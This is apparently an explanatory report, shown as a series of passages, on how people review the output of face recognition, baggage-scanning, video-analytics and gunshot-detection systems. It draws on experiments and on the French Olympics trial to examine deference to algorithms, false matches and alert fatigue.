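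Distrusting the source did not make people less susceptible to the labels. Before the test, 18% of those who would see human decisions said they did not trust a human to identify a person, while only 8% of the computer group distrusted computers. The labels influenced both groups equally.

People defer more to the algorithm when faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the test with 150 people, some of whom saw pairs in which one face had a digitally added mask. Without masks, people accepted 21% of pairs showing different people when the label was "same" and 16% when it was "different". With masks, they accepted 33% and 13%. The gap between people's decision criteria under the two labels more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.45.

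These labels were random and right only half the time, so people had less reason to rely on them than on a partner who sees better than they do. People were just as confident with the masks as without them, so they seem not to have noticed how much the labels influenced their judgment.

Barragan and colleagues then told another group that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The analysis included 497 people, among them a group who saw neither labels nor masks. The gap in criterion shrank to 0.16 for people told 65% and 0.25 for those told 95%. The researchers conclude that reviewers should know the software makes mistakes.

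Knowing an algorithm's error rate might do very little to help a police operator reject false matches. Under a "same" label, people accepted 33% of false matches when they knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, 32% when they believed it was 95% accurate and 29% when they believed it was 65% accurate. The gap between the two labels shrank mainly because people became more willing to overrule a "different" label, and wrongly accepted 21–24% of those pairs instead of 13%. An operator who reviews alerts never sees a "different" label, so this change would not affect her decisions. These figures come from two separate studies with different participants, which makes the comparison less certain.

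### Do people and software do better together?

These labels did not come from a real algorithm, so the experiments cannot show whether a person improves on the software. Carragher and Hancock came closer to answering that question. They based their simulated system on the results of a real algorithm, then reversed some of its correct decisions so that there were errors to catch. In most cases they chose the pairs that scored closest to the threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail.

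In five experiments, people judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, some of them with help from a face recognition system. When the system was more than 90% accurate, people did better with its help than without it. But on average, they never did as well as the system alone. They failed to correct some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

Carragher and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of trust, and so did Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. In every case in the table below, the researchers had told people exactly how accurate the system was.

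| Experiment | People | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the verdict | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two of the five experiments (2022) | 101 | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Trust (2024) | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Time pressure (2025) | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The algorithm also outperformed most people in the research behind *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, even when they had its help. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, compared the results of the five experiments with statistical models of how two partners might combine what they know. According to Mueller and colleagues, people's performance fitted some of the least efficient models. (Other researchers have got better results by combining judgments that the person and the algorithm made separately.)

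However, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches the software's errors. In the trust experiment, a person who agreed with every verdict would have scored 95%, more than the average participant, while catching no errors. A police force that ranked its reviewers by accuracy might promote the ones who never disagree with the software.

A better measure is what people do when the software is wrong. In the last of the five experiments, Carragher and Hancock made the system err on the pairs that people find easiest, which more than 89% of people judge correctly on their own. Participants still often failed to correct the errors. That looks like deference, since most of them would have judged these pairs correctly without a suggested answer.

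### Trust

In the trust experiment, each person judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the system's verdict on the screen. Two of the 40 verdicts were wrong. Seeing the verdicts improved accuracy by a median of 10 percentage points among the 130 people who had said beforehand that they trusted the system, and by 6.25 points among the 30 who didn't trust it. Neither group reached 95%, the system's own accuracy.

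This result is a weak reason to hire people who trust software. The system was right on 38 of the 40 pairs, so agreeing with it was nearly always correct. Each person saw only two system errors, one of them a false match, which is too few to show much about how trust affects someone's ability to catch mistakes.

People can also lose accuracy by trusting the system too little. The average participant made about 3.5 errors with the system's help. At most two of those could have been the system's own errors, so participants must have overturned at least 1.5 correct verdicts each, on average. They seem to have partly expected this. Although they knew that the system was right 95% of the time, they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help, and only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system. Even the three people who had scored 100% alone made between one and three mistakes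 with help. But a few participants got every pair right with the system's help, so it is possible for a person to improve on the system.

### Time pressure

Hua and colleagues showed people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and then removed it. People gave an answer, saw the system's verdict and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The verdict helped most at two seconds, where it made up for most of the accuracy people lost by having less time. Their final answers were right on 77.6% of pairs after two seconds and 79.8% after ten.

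Each person saw six wrong verdicts from the software, or 774 across the whole experiment. In 138 of those cases, the person switched from the correct answer to the wrong one. People switched on a third of these pairs if their first answer had been a guess, but on only 7% if they had been "definitely" sure.

Accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% of its starting level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. Together, the figures imply that people were right about 45% of the time before they saw the wrong verdict and about 27% afterwards. So out of 100 wrong verdicts, people had already made the same mistake on about 55, gave up a correct answer on about 18 and corrected the verdict on about 27.

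Here too, people failed to see the error more often than they deferred to the system, but the numbers are rough. They include cases where the system wrongly rejected a genuine match, and the faces had disappeared by the time people saw the verdict, which probably made people easier to sway. The pairs were also very difficult. Hua and colleagues had expected people to accept more of the system's errors when they had less time, but the differences between the time limits were not statistically significant. With only two errors at each time limit, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

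### Rare false matches

In most of these experiments, half the pairs showed different people, whereas almost everyone at a passport gate uses their own passport. When false pairs are rare, people get used to answering "same" and miss more of them. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of false pairs when these made up half the test, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth.

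To make the task more realistic, Mueller and colleagues showed 110 people living in London 160 pairs of faces that reflected the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with the output of a real algorithm, which they were told was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The algorithm got every pair right, so people could have scored 100% by copying it, but nobody did.

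Half of the participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", while the other half saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Both groups improved equally at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. But people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match", and the verdict raised their confidence as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones. Those who saw the score sensibly changed their minds less when it was close to 0.5.

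Mueller and colleagues conclude that a plain verdict can bias people towards accepting matches. But a third group of 111 people, who knew nothing about any algorithm, leaned towards "match" about as much as people who saw the plain verdict. The rarity of false pairs may therefore have created this habit on its own, and the score may have protected people from it. Because the algorithm never made a mistake, the experiment also cannot show whether the score would help people catch one.

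False matches are much rarer in live facial recognition than in any of these tests. About one in 170 alerts in London's 2026 log was false, whereas nine of the 12 pairs in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues showed different people, so their volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Suppose a police reviewer could tell the hardest pairs apart as well as those volunteers, with a d′ of 1.24, but was as inclined to say yes as Ben, the invented reviewer with a c of −0.5. She would accept about 45% of the false matches instead of 21%. In the earlier example of a million comparisons at the strict setting, she would accept four or five of the ten false alerts instead of two.

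## What happens when the machine returns a list of candidates?

When a detective has a picture of an unknown thief, the software compares that picture, known as the probe, with every photograph in a gallery. It returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces by score. The detective or a trained reviewer then decides which of them, if any, is the thief, whereas an officer checking a live alert has only one pair of faces to judge.

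If the gallery has no photograph of the thief, the software still ranks the most similar stranger first, and everybody on the list is innocent of the theft. A threshold can prevent this by excluding candidates whose similarity scores are too low. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by American scientific advisers, many systems use a threshold, so a search can return no candidates. British police chiefs abandoned their stricter threshold for the Police National Database because detectives don't like empty lists.

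### Why a bigger gallery finds closer look-alikes

Suppose the thief is missing from a gallery of G people, and p is the chance that two different people score above the threshold. Then, roughly:

chance of at least one false candidate = 1 − (1 − p)^G

If the chance of falsely matching any one stranger is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is 0.5% in a gallery of 500 people, 5% in one of 5,000, 21% in one of 24,000 and practically 100% in one of a million. Without a threshold, the best match among a million strangers usually looks more like the thief than the best match among 500, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village.

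The culprit's score doesn't depend on how many strangers the police add to the gallery. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that as galleries grow, strangers' scores rise while those of genuine matches hardly change. A large gallery is therefore mainly a problem when the culprit isn't in it. Tests that search only for people known to be in the gallery will miss this problem. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes an American government test in which the leading algorithms placed the right person in the top ten in 80–97% of searches of 1.6 million police photographs, and gallery size usually made only a modest difference.

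### Passport staff and trained examiners

White and colleagues tested how well people use these lists. The Australian Passport Office compares each applicant's photograph with existing passport photographs to catch people applying under a second name. The researchers took photographs from real applications and used the office's software, made by Cognitec, to find the eight most similar faces among more than a million. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older passport photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces so that their order gave no clue to which one was the applicant.

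In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit per list got 45% of the lists right when the applicant was a middle-aged adult and 39% when the applicant was a child. In the second, everyone had 18 seconds per list. The 48 untrained people scored 47.6%, and 24 passport officers who check such lists as part of their job scored about the same, at 48.1%. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%.

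Anyone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50%, more than the passport officers, without ever catching a fraudster. The officers caught some fraudsters, but they also often picked the wrong person.

The examiners picked the wrong person less often than everyone else, and that is the error that matters most to an innocent person. They were right about 25 percentage points more often when the applicant wasn't on the list, and about 20 points less likely to pick somebody else when the applicant was. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else did. These averages are rough because they come from only seven examiners. The office also had no formal test for choosing examiners, so it's unclear whether training made them good or whether people who were already good ended up in the job. Experience alone doesn't seem to help. The officers and examiners had been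 in their jobs for between two months and 26 years, and their scores, which ranged from 20% to 85%, had no relationship with their length of service.

People did much better in an older experiment with ten faces per list, making mistakes on about 30% of the lists. Those pictures were taken only minutes apart, whereas the passport photographs were often taken several years apart. Ageing can explain why people failed to recognise an applicant who was there, but not why they so often picked a stranger when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues blame the software, which had searched over a million photographs for strangers who looked like the applicant. In the older experiment, people had chosen the strangers for the lists from a much smaller collection.

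People usually find faces from other ethnic groups harder to match, but in the second experiment they did slightly better on lists for non-white applicants (52%) than for white ones (48%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to choose from and may have found closer look-alikes. White and colleagues are not certain of this explanation, but it fits Argueta and colleagues' point that the chance of finding a look-alike depends on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Adding a million women to a gallery barely affects a search for a man. By the same reasoning, if police have photographed an unusually large share of one ethnic group, its members are more likely to resemble the person in a probe, even if the algorithm works equally well on every pair of faces.

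These scores don't transfer directly to police work. Most pictures from security cameras are worse than passport photographs, which should make real searches harder. The software is also more than a decade old. The applicant was present in half the lists, whereas one estimate puts fraud at 1 in 400 passport applications, and people tend to miss more targets when they are that rare. A detective usually can't know beforehand how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery.

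### Longer lists and better algorithms

A longer candidate list can include a culprit whom the software ranked 30th, but it can also make reviewers less accurate. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) tested the effect of list length on inexperienced and experienced reviewers. One experiment used Australian government face examiners and lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With 100 faces, both groups picked the wrong person more often and the right person less often, took longer, and felt less confident.

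When people searched a candidate list, their correct answers tended to come quickly. If they didn't find a match, they seem to have started guessing, and were often wrong. A supervisor might therefore be suspicious of a match found only after a long search through a long list. In an American case that ended in a wrongful arrest, the list had 243 faces and the examiner picked the ninth.

A longer list can help only if the software often ranks the right person low. This rarely happens with good photographs, as tests of the Police National Database's algorithm showed. With a blurred photograph, the right person may be further down the list, but the blur also makes it harder for the operator to tell that person from the 99 others on a list of 100.

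Better software can make the candidates harder for people to tell apart. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared lists from older algorithms with lists from newer ones based on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. According to Argueta and colleagues, people did worse with the newer lists, both at picking the right person when he was there and at rejecting everyone when he wasn't. Much of an older algorithm's list is people who, to a human, look obviously different from the culprit. A newer algorithm returns fewer of these, so the wrong candidates on its list are ones a person would also confuse with him.

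This doesn't mean that police should keep their old software. The person and the software have to be judged together:

chance of finding the culprit = chance he is on the list × chance the reviewer then picks him

Suppose an older algorithm lists the right person in 90% of searches, and the reviewer picks him 60% of the time when he is listed. Together they find him in 54% of searches. If a newer algorithm lists him 99% of the time, the combined result improves only if the reviewer still picks him more than about 55% of the time when he is listed. The newer algorithm could therefore lose its whole advantage if its closer look-alikes lowered the reviewer's success rate by only five or six percentage points.

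When the culprit is missing from the gallery, a newer algorithm used without a threshold returns strangers who look more like the culprit than an older algorithm's candidates would. But the newer algorithm is also better at separating true matches from false ones, so police can set a high minimum similarity score and miss fewer real culprits as a result of it. Police who buy the better algorithm but still require a full list of candidates from every search lose much of this benefit.

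### Scores and criminal records

Candidate lists often come with similarity scores and personal details. Stewart and Kukucka, in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), tested how these affect people's choices. They showed 149 members of the public two probe images from real criminal investigations, each with a list of three candidates. None of the candidates was the culprit, as far as the researchers knew. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the faces. In the other, they randomly assigned the three men different backgrounds: convictions for similar crimes, being in prison when the crime happened, and past service in the Coast Guard.

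Some 74% of participants picked someone from the first list and 57% from the second, although the candidates weren't very good look-alikes. Only one had an average similarity rating above the midpoint of the scale. Some participants may have assumed that one of the three faces must be a match, but a detective given a candidate list might assume the same.

A higher score made participants rate a face as more similar to the probe, with an average of 4.2 out of 7 for the face marked 98 and 3.2 for the one marked 84. Yet they picked the three faces almost equally often. The convictions did affect which face they picked. Of those who picked somebody on that list, 51% picked the man with similar convictions, 23% the Coast Guard veteran, and 26% the man who had been in prison at the time and couldn't have committed the crime. Many participants were clearly not paying close attention. Only 21 of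 the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked about six simple statements.

The first task used white men's faces and the second used Black men's, so the experiment can't show that convictions sway people more than scores do. Rank also affected professionals in a 2012 experiment described by Stewart and Kukucka. Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners, who spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

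A detective could reasonably think that a man with robbery convictions is more likely to have committed a robbery. But if the reviewer lets those convictions influence their judgment of whether the faces match, the detective receives the match and the convictions as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the convictions helped produce the match.

### From the list to the line-up

Once a reviewer has chosen a candidate, police may show that person's photograph to a witness. In a photo line-up, the suspect appears among "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks a filler, the police know the choice is wrong and arrest nobody. Everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so the list has no such safeguard. Stewart and Kukucka borrow the phrase "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer", which describes line-ups where everyone is a suspect.

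Argueta and colleagues tested whether fillers still protect an innocent suspect when facial recognition found him. They recruited 104 students, who each did six line-ups. Before each line-up, the students studied a photograph of a man, then sorted eight more photographs into those of him and those of other people until every one was in the right pile. After a minute's break, they saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man.

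Some line-ups contained the man himself. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the stranger whom a face recognition algorithm ranked most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The five fillers for each man stayed the same, and the algorithm had ranked them only 21st to 25th in similarity. The students completed 622 line-ups in all.

| Who was in the suspect's place | Picked him | Picked any filler | Average per filler | Picked nobody |
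|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from about 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

In a fair line-up, a witness should be no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than to pick any one filler. The two smaller galleries came close to this standard. With the largest gallery, students picked the look-alike about 2.4 times as often as the average filler.

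Resemblance may not explain all of the jump from 8% to 20%. The students also picked fillers more often in the line-ups from the largest gallery, even though gallery size does not affect the fillers. That increase could be chance, or it could reflect a difference between the two phases of the experiment. The line-ups from the largest gallery came only from the second phase, in which the researchers had replaced two of the six men, whereas the results for the smaller galleries combine both phases. The new men may have been harder to remember, or the second group of students may have been readier to pick somebody.

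One way to allow for this is to count only the line-ups in which a student picked someone. The look-alike's share of those picks rose from 20% to 32%. This increase is smaller and could be due to chance, since students made only 65 picks at the largest gallery size. The test is strict, because a good look-alike should also tempt students who would otherwise have picked no one. The effect is probably real, but "more than doubled" is an unreliable estimate of its size.

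The algorithm's similarity scores also rose oddly as the gallery grew. On a scale where identical pictures score 1, the average similarity between the man and his look-alike was 0.18 with 500 photographs, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000. The first increase, which was tenfold, added 0.07, while the second, which was less than fivefold, added 0.16. The largest gallery came from a later version of the dataset, which may be part of the reason. If that version listed even one of the men under two identities, the algorithm would probably have returned a photograph of the same man as his look-alike. The researchers had cleaned both versions, so this may not have happened.

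The experiment used only eight men, all African American, and only six of them appeared in the line-ups from the largest gallery. The witnesses were students at one university who had carefully studied several photographs a minute earlier, whereas a real witness may have seen a stranger briefly, weeks before. No examiner chose the candidates. A good examiner would have rejected some of them, though the ones she accepted would probably have been close look-alikes. But police galleries can be far larger than the experiment's. The one in the case with 243 candidates held about 49 million photographs.

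Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 10, students who picked somebody had an average confidence of 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not significantly higher than with the smallest. These averages also include picks of fillers, which made up two-thirds of the picks with the largest gallery, so they don't show how confident people were about the look-alike. When the right man was in the line-up, average confidence was 7.5, so a confident witness was still more likely to be correct.

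### Why the witness doesn't corroborate the search

Corroboration means evidence against a suspect that doesn't come from the machine's output. A witness who picks the candidate from six photographs may provide only weak corroboration, even if nobody prompted her and she has never heard that police used facial recognition. The software put him in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, and she picks him for the same reason. If he is innocent, the resemblance that caused the false match may well mislead her too. Barragan and colleagues expect the false matches of modern algorithms to be mostly between people who share features that humans notice.

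By contrast, police might suspect a man because his phone was near the crime. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look like the culprit or for the witness to pick him over a filler. Her picking him would then be a second coincidence, separate from the phone's location, so it is fairly strong evidence against him.

The strength of her evidence is a ratio:

strength of a pick = chance she picks him if he is guilty ÷ chance she picks him if he is innocent

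In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, students picked the right man 55% of the time and the look-alike from the smallest gallery 8% of the time, a ratio of about 6.7. With the largest gallery, the ratio was about 2.7. If a detective initially thought a candidate was as likely to be guilty as not, the witness's pick should raise that probability to 87% with the smallest gallery but only 73% with the largest. If he started at 10%, which may be more realistic when the culprit might not be in the gallery, a pick with the largest gallery should raise it to 23%. The experiment was small, but the trend doesn't depend on its exact numbers. As the gallery grows and the look-alike becomes a near double, the ratio approaches 1, which would mean the witness's pick provides no evidence of guilt.

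A real witness may know things that the picture doesn't show, such as the culprit's height or voice, which could give her a reason to doubt the candidate. A line-up of faces gives her little chance to use that knowledge. Better fillers would help to some extent, because if all six people resembled the culprit equally, an innocent suspect would be in no more danger than the others. But the witness would then find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect.

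The same objection applies to a second examiner. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the second examiner compares the probe directly with the chosen candidate, without looking at the list. This keeps the other faces from distracting her, but the software and a colleague have already selected that candidate for resembling the probe. She also can't see whether five other people on the list resembled it just as closely.

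If the gallery holds several photographs of the top candidate but only one ranks near the top, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery, according to research cited by Argueta and colleagues. To show that a candidate committed the crime, detectives need evidence other than his face, such as phone records, stolen goods or his whereabouts at the time. Psychologists' guidelines in the United States advise police to have evidence against a person before putting him in a line-up. Indiana now requires evidence beyond the facial recognition result before police put someone identified that way in a line-up.

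## How do operators handle alerts from cameras, scanners and microphones?

People who watch security cameras or X-rays of bags spend nearly the whole shift looking at pictures in which nothing is wrong. France's national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of AI video analysis around the Paris Olympics. Railways, airports and schools therefore use software that raises an alert when it detects something, such as a person on the tracks. Operators then have fewer pictures to watch but many alerts to judge, most of which need no action.

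### Why watching is hard

People's attention fades when they watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Rarity makes people more likely to miss a target even when they haven't been watching for long, just as it makes them more likely to miss a false face match. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

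Software can compensate for both problems, but it can also raise many false alerts. People who see a lot of false alerts become slower to act or stop acting, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

An operator can make a mistake by ignoring an alert or by trusting the system when it gives none. Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and assuming that all is well without one "reliance". False alerts tend to reduce compliance. A system that seldom misses anything encourages reliance, so when it does miss a bomb, the operator is likely to miss it too. The same operator can make both mistakes in one shift, and telling her to "trust the system more" would correct the first but make the second worse.

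### Airport screeners and hidden bombs

Researchers can measure both mistakes at airports by showing professional screeners X-ray images of fake bombs. Many scanners now draw a red frame around anything that might be explosive. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) analysed the decisions of 98 screeners from one international airport. Each screener saw 384 images for up to 15 seconds each. Sixteen images showed a bomb built into an electronic device such as a laptop or a kettle, and 32 showed a gun or a knife hidden in the same way.

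The researchers drew the frames themselves to imitate a detector of realistic quality. They framed 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of the alarms were correct. Some screeners saw the electronic devices in separate trays, as at most airports, while others saw them packed in bags, where they are harder to inspect. A comparison group saw the trays without frames.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
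|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners acted on | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that screeners acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found, implied by these figures | about 54% | about 39% |
| Bombs the detector framed | 75% | 75% |

When the bombs were in trays, screeners who saw the frames found significantly more of them than the comparison group did. But in both settings, they found far fewer than the detector had marked. They rejected roughly half of the correct alarms, even though a red frame surrounded the bomb. The frames made no difference to how well they found guns and knives, which the detector wasn't designed to detect.

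Huegli and colleagues attribute the rejected alarms to the cry-wolf effect and the bombs missed without an alarm to excessive reliance on the detector. The evidence doesn't clearly show excessive reliance. A screener might miss an unframed bomb because she took the missing frame to mean the bag was safe, or because she couldn't recognise a bomb inside a laptop with or without a frame. Checking how often the comparison group found the same four bombs would help distinguish these explanations, but the analysis compares only detection of all 16. The comparison group did worse overall than the aided screeners, so they probably missed many of those four as well.

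There is better evidence that screeners were readier to clear an image when the devices were packed in bags. Applying the earlier formulas to the averages for framed images gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 for both trays and bags, but a criterion (c) of about 0.5 for trays and 0.75 for bags. Screeners could apparently tell correct alarms from false ones about equally well in both settings, but they needed more evidence before stopping a bag. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and the difference in how often they acted on false alarms (13% for trays, 8% for bags) could be due to chance.

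Screeners who described the detector as more trustworthy in a questionnaire were no more likely to act on its alarms or to rely on it when it raised no alarm.

The researchers recommend sending every framed bag to a hand search or a test for traces of explosive, instead of letting the screener decide which alarms to act on. The screener would still look for bombs that the detector had missed. With devices left in bags, the figures imply that this would raise detection from about 39% to about 80%, provided the search found every bomb and screeners stayed as careful with the other bags. Staff would also have to open about 128 of every 1,000 harmless bags instead of about 35, which an airport might find too slow. The case for this change gets stronger as detectors improve. Airports and manufacturers told the researchers in 2020 that newer scanners might soon raise false alarms on fewer than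 5% of bags, though this was a forecast rather than a test result.

Two earlier experiments support the recommendation. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared screeners who had no detector, screeners who judged a detector's alarms on the screen, and a system that made decisions automatically based on the alarms. The automated system detected the most explosives but produced slightly more false alarms. When screeners judged the alarms themselves, those with less than a year in the job benefited substantially from the detector.

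The other experiment, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger's *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), varied the detector's quality. When the detector raised false alarms on 20% of bags and only 30% of its alarms were right, screeners ignored about half the correct alarms on bombs that were hard to see. If fewer than half of a system's alarms are right, the researchers advise employers to give clear instructions on how to respond to them. At a real airport, almost none of the alarms are right because almost nobody carries a bomb.

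### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

The French evaluation shows how operators handle such alerts at work. A law of May 2023 allowed police and transport companies to use software to analyse camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software could look for eight things, including people in forbidden areas, abandoned objects, dense crowds, fires and guns, but could not recognise faces. The Paris police, SNCF and the Paris transport company RATP used software from Wintics, while Cannes used a rival product from Videtics.

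| User and period | What the software looked for | Alerts | False | Useful in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | People in forbidden areas | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Dense crowds | 346 | 12% | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 78% | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 62% | 21 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Dense crowds | 401 | 10% | not separately counted |

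The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas, people or vehicles going the wrong way, and dense crowds. It was poor at recognising abandoned objects. Much of SNCF's trouble came from station furniture, puddles and reflections, and the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for luggage. It failed at detecting fires, which it confused with illuminated signs and flashing lights, and at detecting people who had fallen over. In Cannes it once reported the pavement as a person on the ground.

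The software's detection of crowd movement was hard to assess because RATP had set it to respond only to very fast movement and got no alerts during the Olympics. Users often chose settings like this to spare their operators too many alerts, so a low rate of false alerts may be partly due to settings that excluded most of what happened.

The last column matters more to an operator than the error rate. About 75% of RATP's 2,085 Olympic alerts were technically correct, but only 14, or about one in 150 of all alerts, were useful in practice. Most of the other correct alerts were presumably like SNCF's alerts about cleaning equipment, which made up 81 of the 102 abandoned objects the software correctly identified there. The software had found what its users had told it to find, but nobody needed to do anything. To an operator, this is close to a false alert, and it could produce the same cry-wolf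 effect even though the published accuracy looks respectable.

Few alerts led to an intervention. SNCF staff intervened three times during the Olympics, each time because someone had entered a forbidden area, and once during the Paralympics for an abandoned object. One of the intruders was on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord and had tried to get under a locomotive. The Paris police intervened once, although they reported that 55 alerts during the Paralympics let the command room "trigger an action". RATP claims 62 operational interventions, but the Comité d'évaluation describes these as alerts that operators passed to the security control room, and says that only a few led to an intervention.

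Heavy policing explains part of this. Thousands of officers were already where crowds gathered, and they would have noticed a dangerous crush without any software. The committee found the alerts most useful where few people were on patrol, such as on an uninhabited island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. An alert is also useful only if somebody can get there in time. SNCF did not use the software at stations where no officer could respond quickly, while RATP halved its response time after an alert.

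### What the French operators did with their alerts

Alerts can overwhelm a control room. During the Cannes film festival in May 2024, the software raised 37,194 of them. The city assigned one police officer per shift, day and night. The festival lasts 12 days, so the officer on duty faced an average of about 130 alerts an hour, or one every 28 seconds. The officers handled 25,639 and did not get to the other 11,555. No alert required anyone to go to the scene.

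The city then switched to better-placed cameras, worked more closely with the supplier and raised the threshold for alerts. By the Christmas market, the officers, who had been discouraged in the spring, thought the system was promising. It now detected soldiers' rifles, which it had missed before, and toy pistols. Officers went to check only one alert, which was for a blunt katana that someone had won at the funfair.

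Operators at RATP and SNCF liked the software from the start, and nearly all wanted to keep it. One at SNCF said the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. But a police operator in Paris called the software "maybe the future, not the present". He and his colleagues had no sound to announce alerts, so they had to keep checking the screen for them.

The alerts gave the type of event but didn't mark it on the picture, so operators sometimes had to search for the cause. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred not to have one so that its staff would analyse the picture without being influenced. The experiments with labelled faces partly support SNCF's view, since people's judgements shifted towards the label they saw. However, an operator who can't find the cause of an alert in a crowded station may dismiss it, as the airport screeners did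 even when a frame showed them where to look.

The trial can't show how many real incidents operators or software missed. To find out, someone would have had to watch the same video without the software's help, or stage incidents and check whether they were detected. The committee repeatedly asked for this, but users did it only occasionally. The numbers also come from the organisations that used the software, whose representatives formed one of the two groups on the committee. The Paris police collected no statistics during the Olympics.

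The trial was due to end in March 2025. A committee of the French Senate found the results too limited to justify keeping or abandoning the system. Parliament extended the trial until the end of 2027 and then, in a law of 18 August 2026 known as RIPOST, until the end of 2030. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) explains that the new law also covers particularly exposed buildings and public places, even when no event is taking place. The Constitutional Council limited authorisations for permanently threatened sites to three months, though officials can renew them. It upheld nearly everything else, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complains in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

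Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports a debate in which the senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie listed the detections that had failed and accused the government of disguising a move to make the system permanent. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the system an indispensable aid for people facing a wall of screens. A longer trial is a reasonable response to inconclusive results, but only if someone measures what the first trial did not.

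In February 2026 the French National Assembly approved, at first reading, a trial of software that monitors shoppers for signs of theft, such as slipping a product into a bag. A shopkeeper who receives an alert from this software acts as operator, reviewer and guard. AFP's *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol* quotes the bill's sponsor, Paul Midy, as saying that 2,000 to 3,000 French shops already used it, although it was not legal.

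### Gunshots

A reviewer gets much less information from microphones than from cameras. The best-known microphone system is ShotSpotter, which the American company SoundThinking sells to cities. Its software locates a bang by comparing when the sound reached several microphones, and estimates whether it was a gunshot or something else, such as a firework. An employee in one of SoundThinking's review centres then listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The police officer who drives to the scene normally gets only the result of this review.

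According to details the Associated Press published in 2023, the company instructed reviewers to consider whether the sound had the rhythm of gunfire and whether the pattern on the screen looked like a Christmas tree lying on its side. These are matters of judgment, and reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, because the police often find nothing, whether or not a gun was fired.

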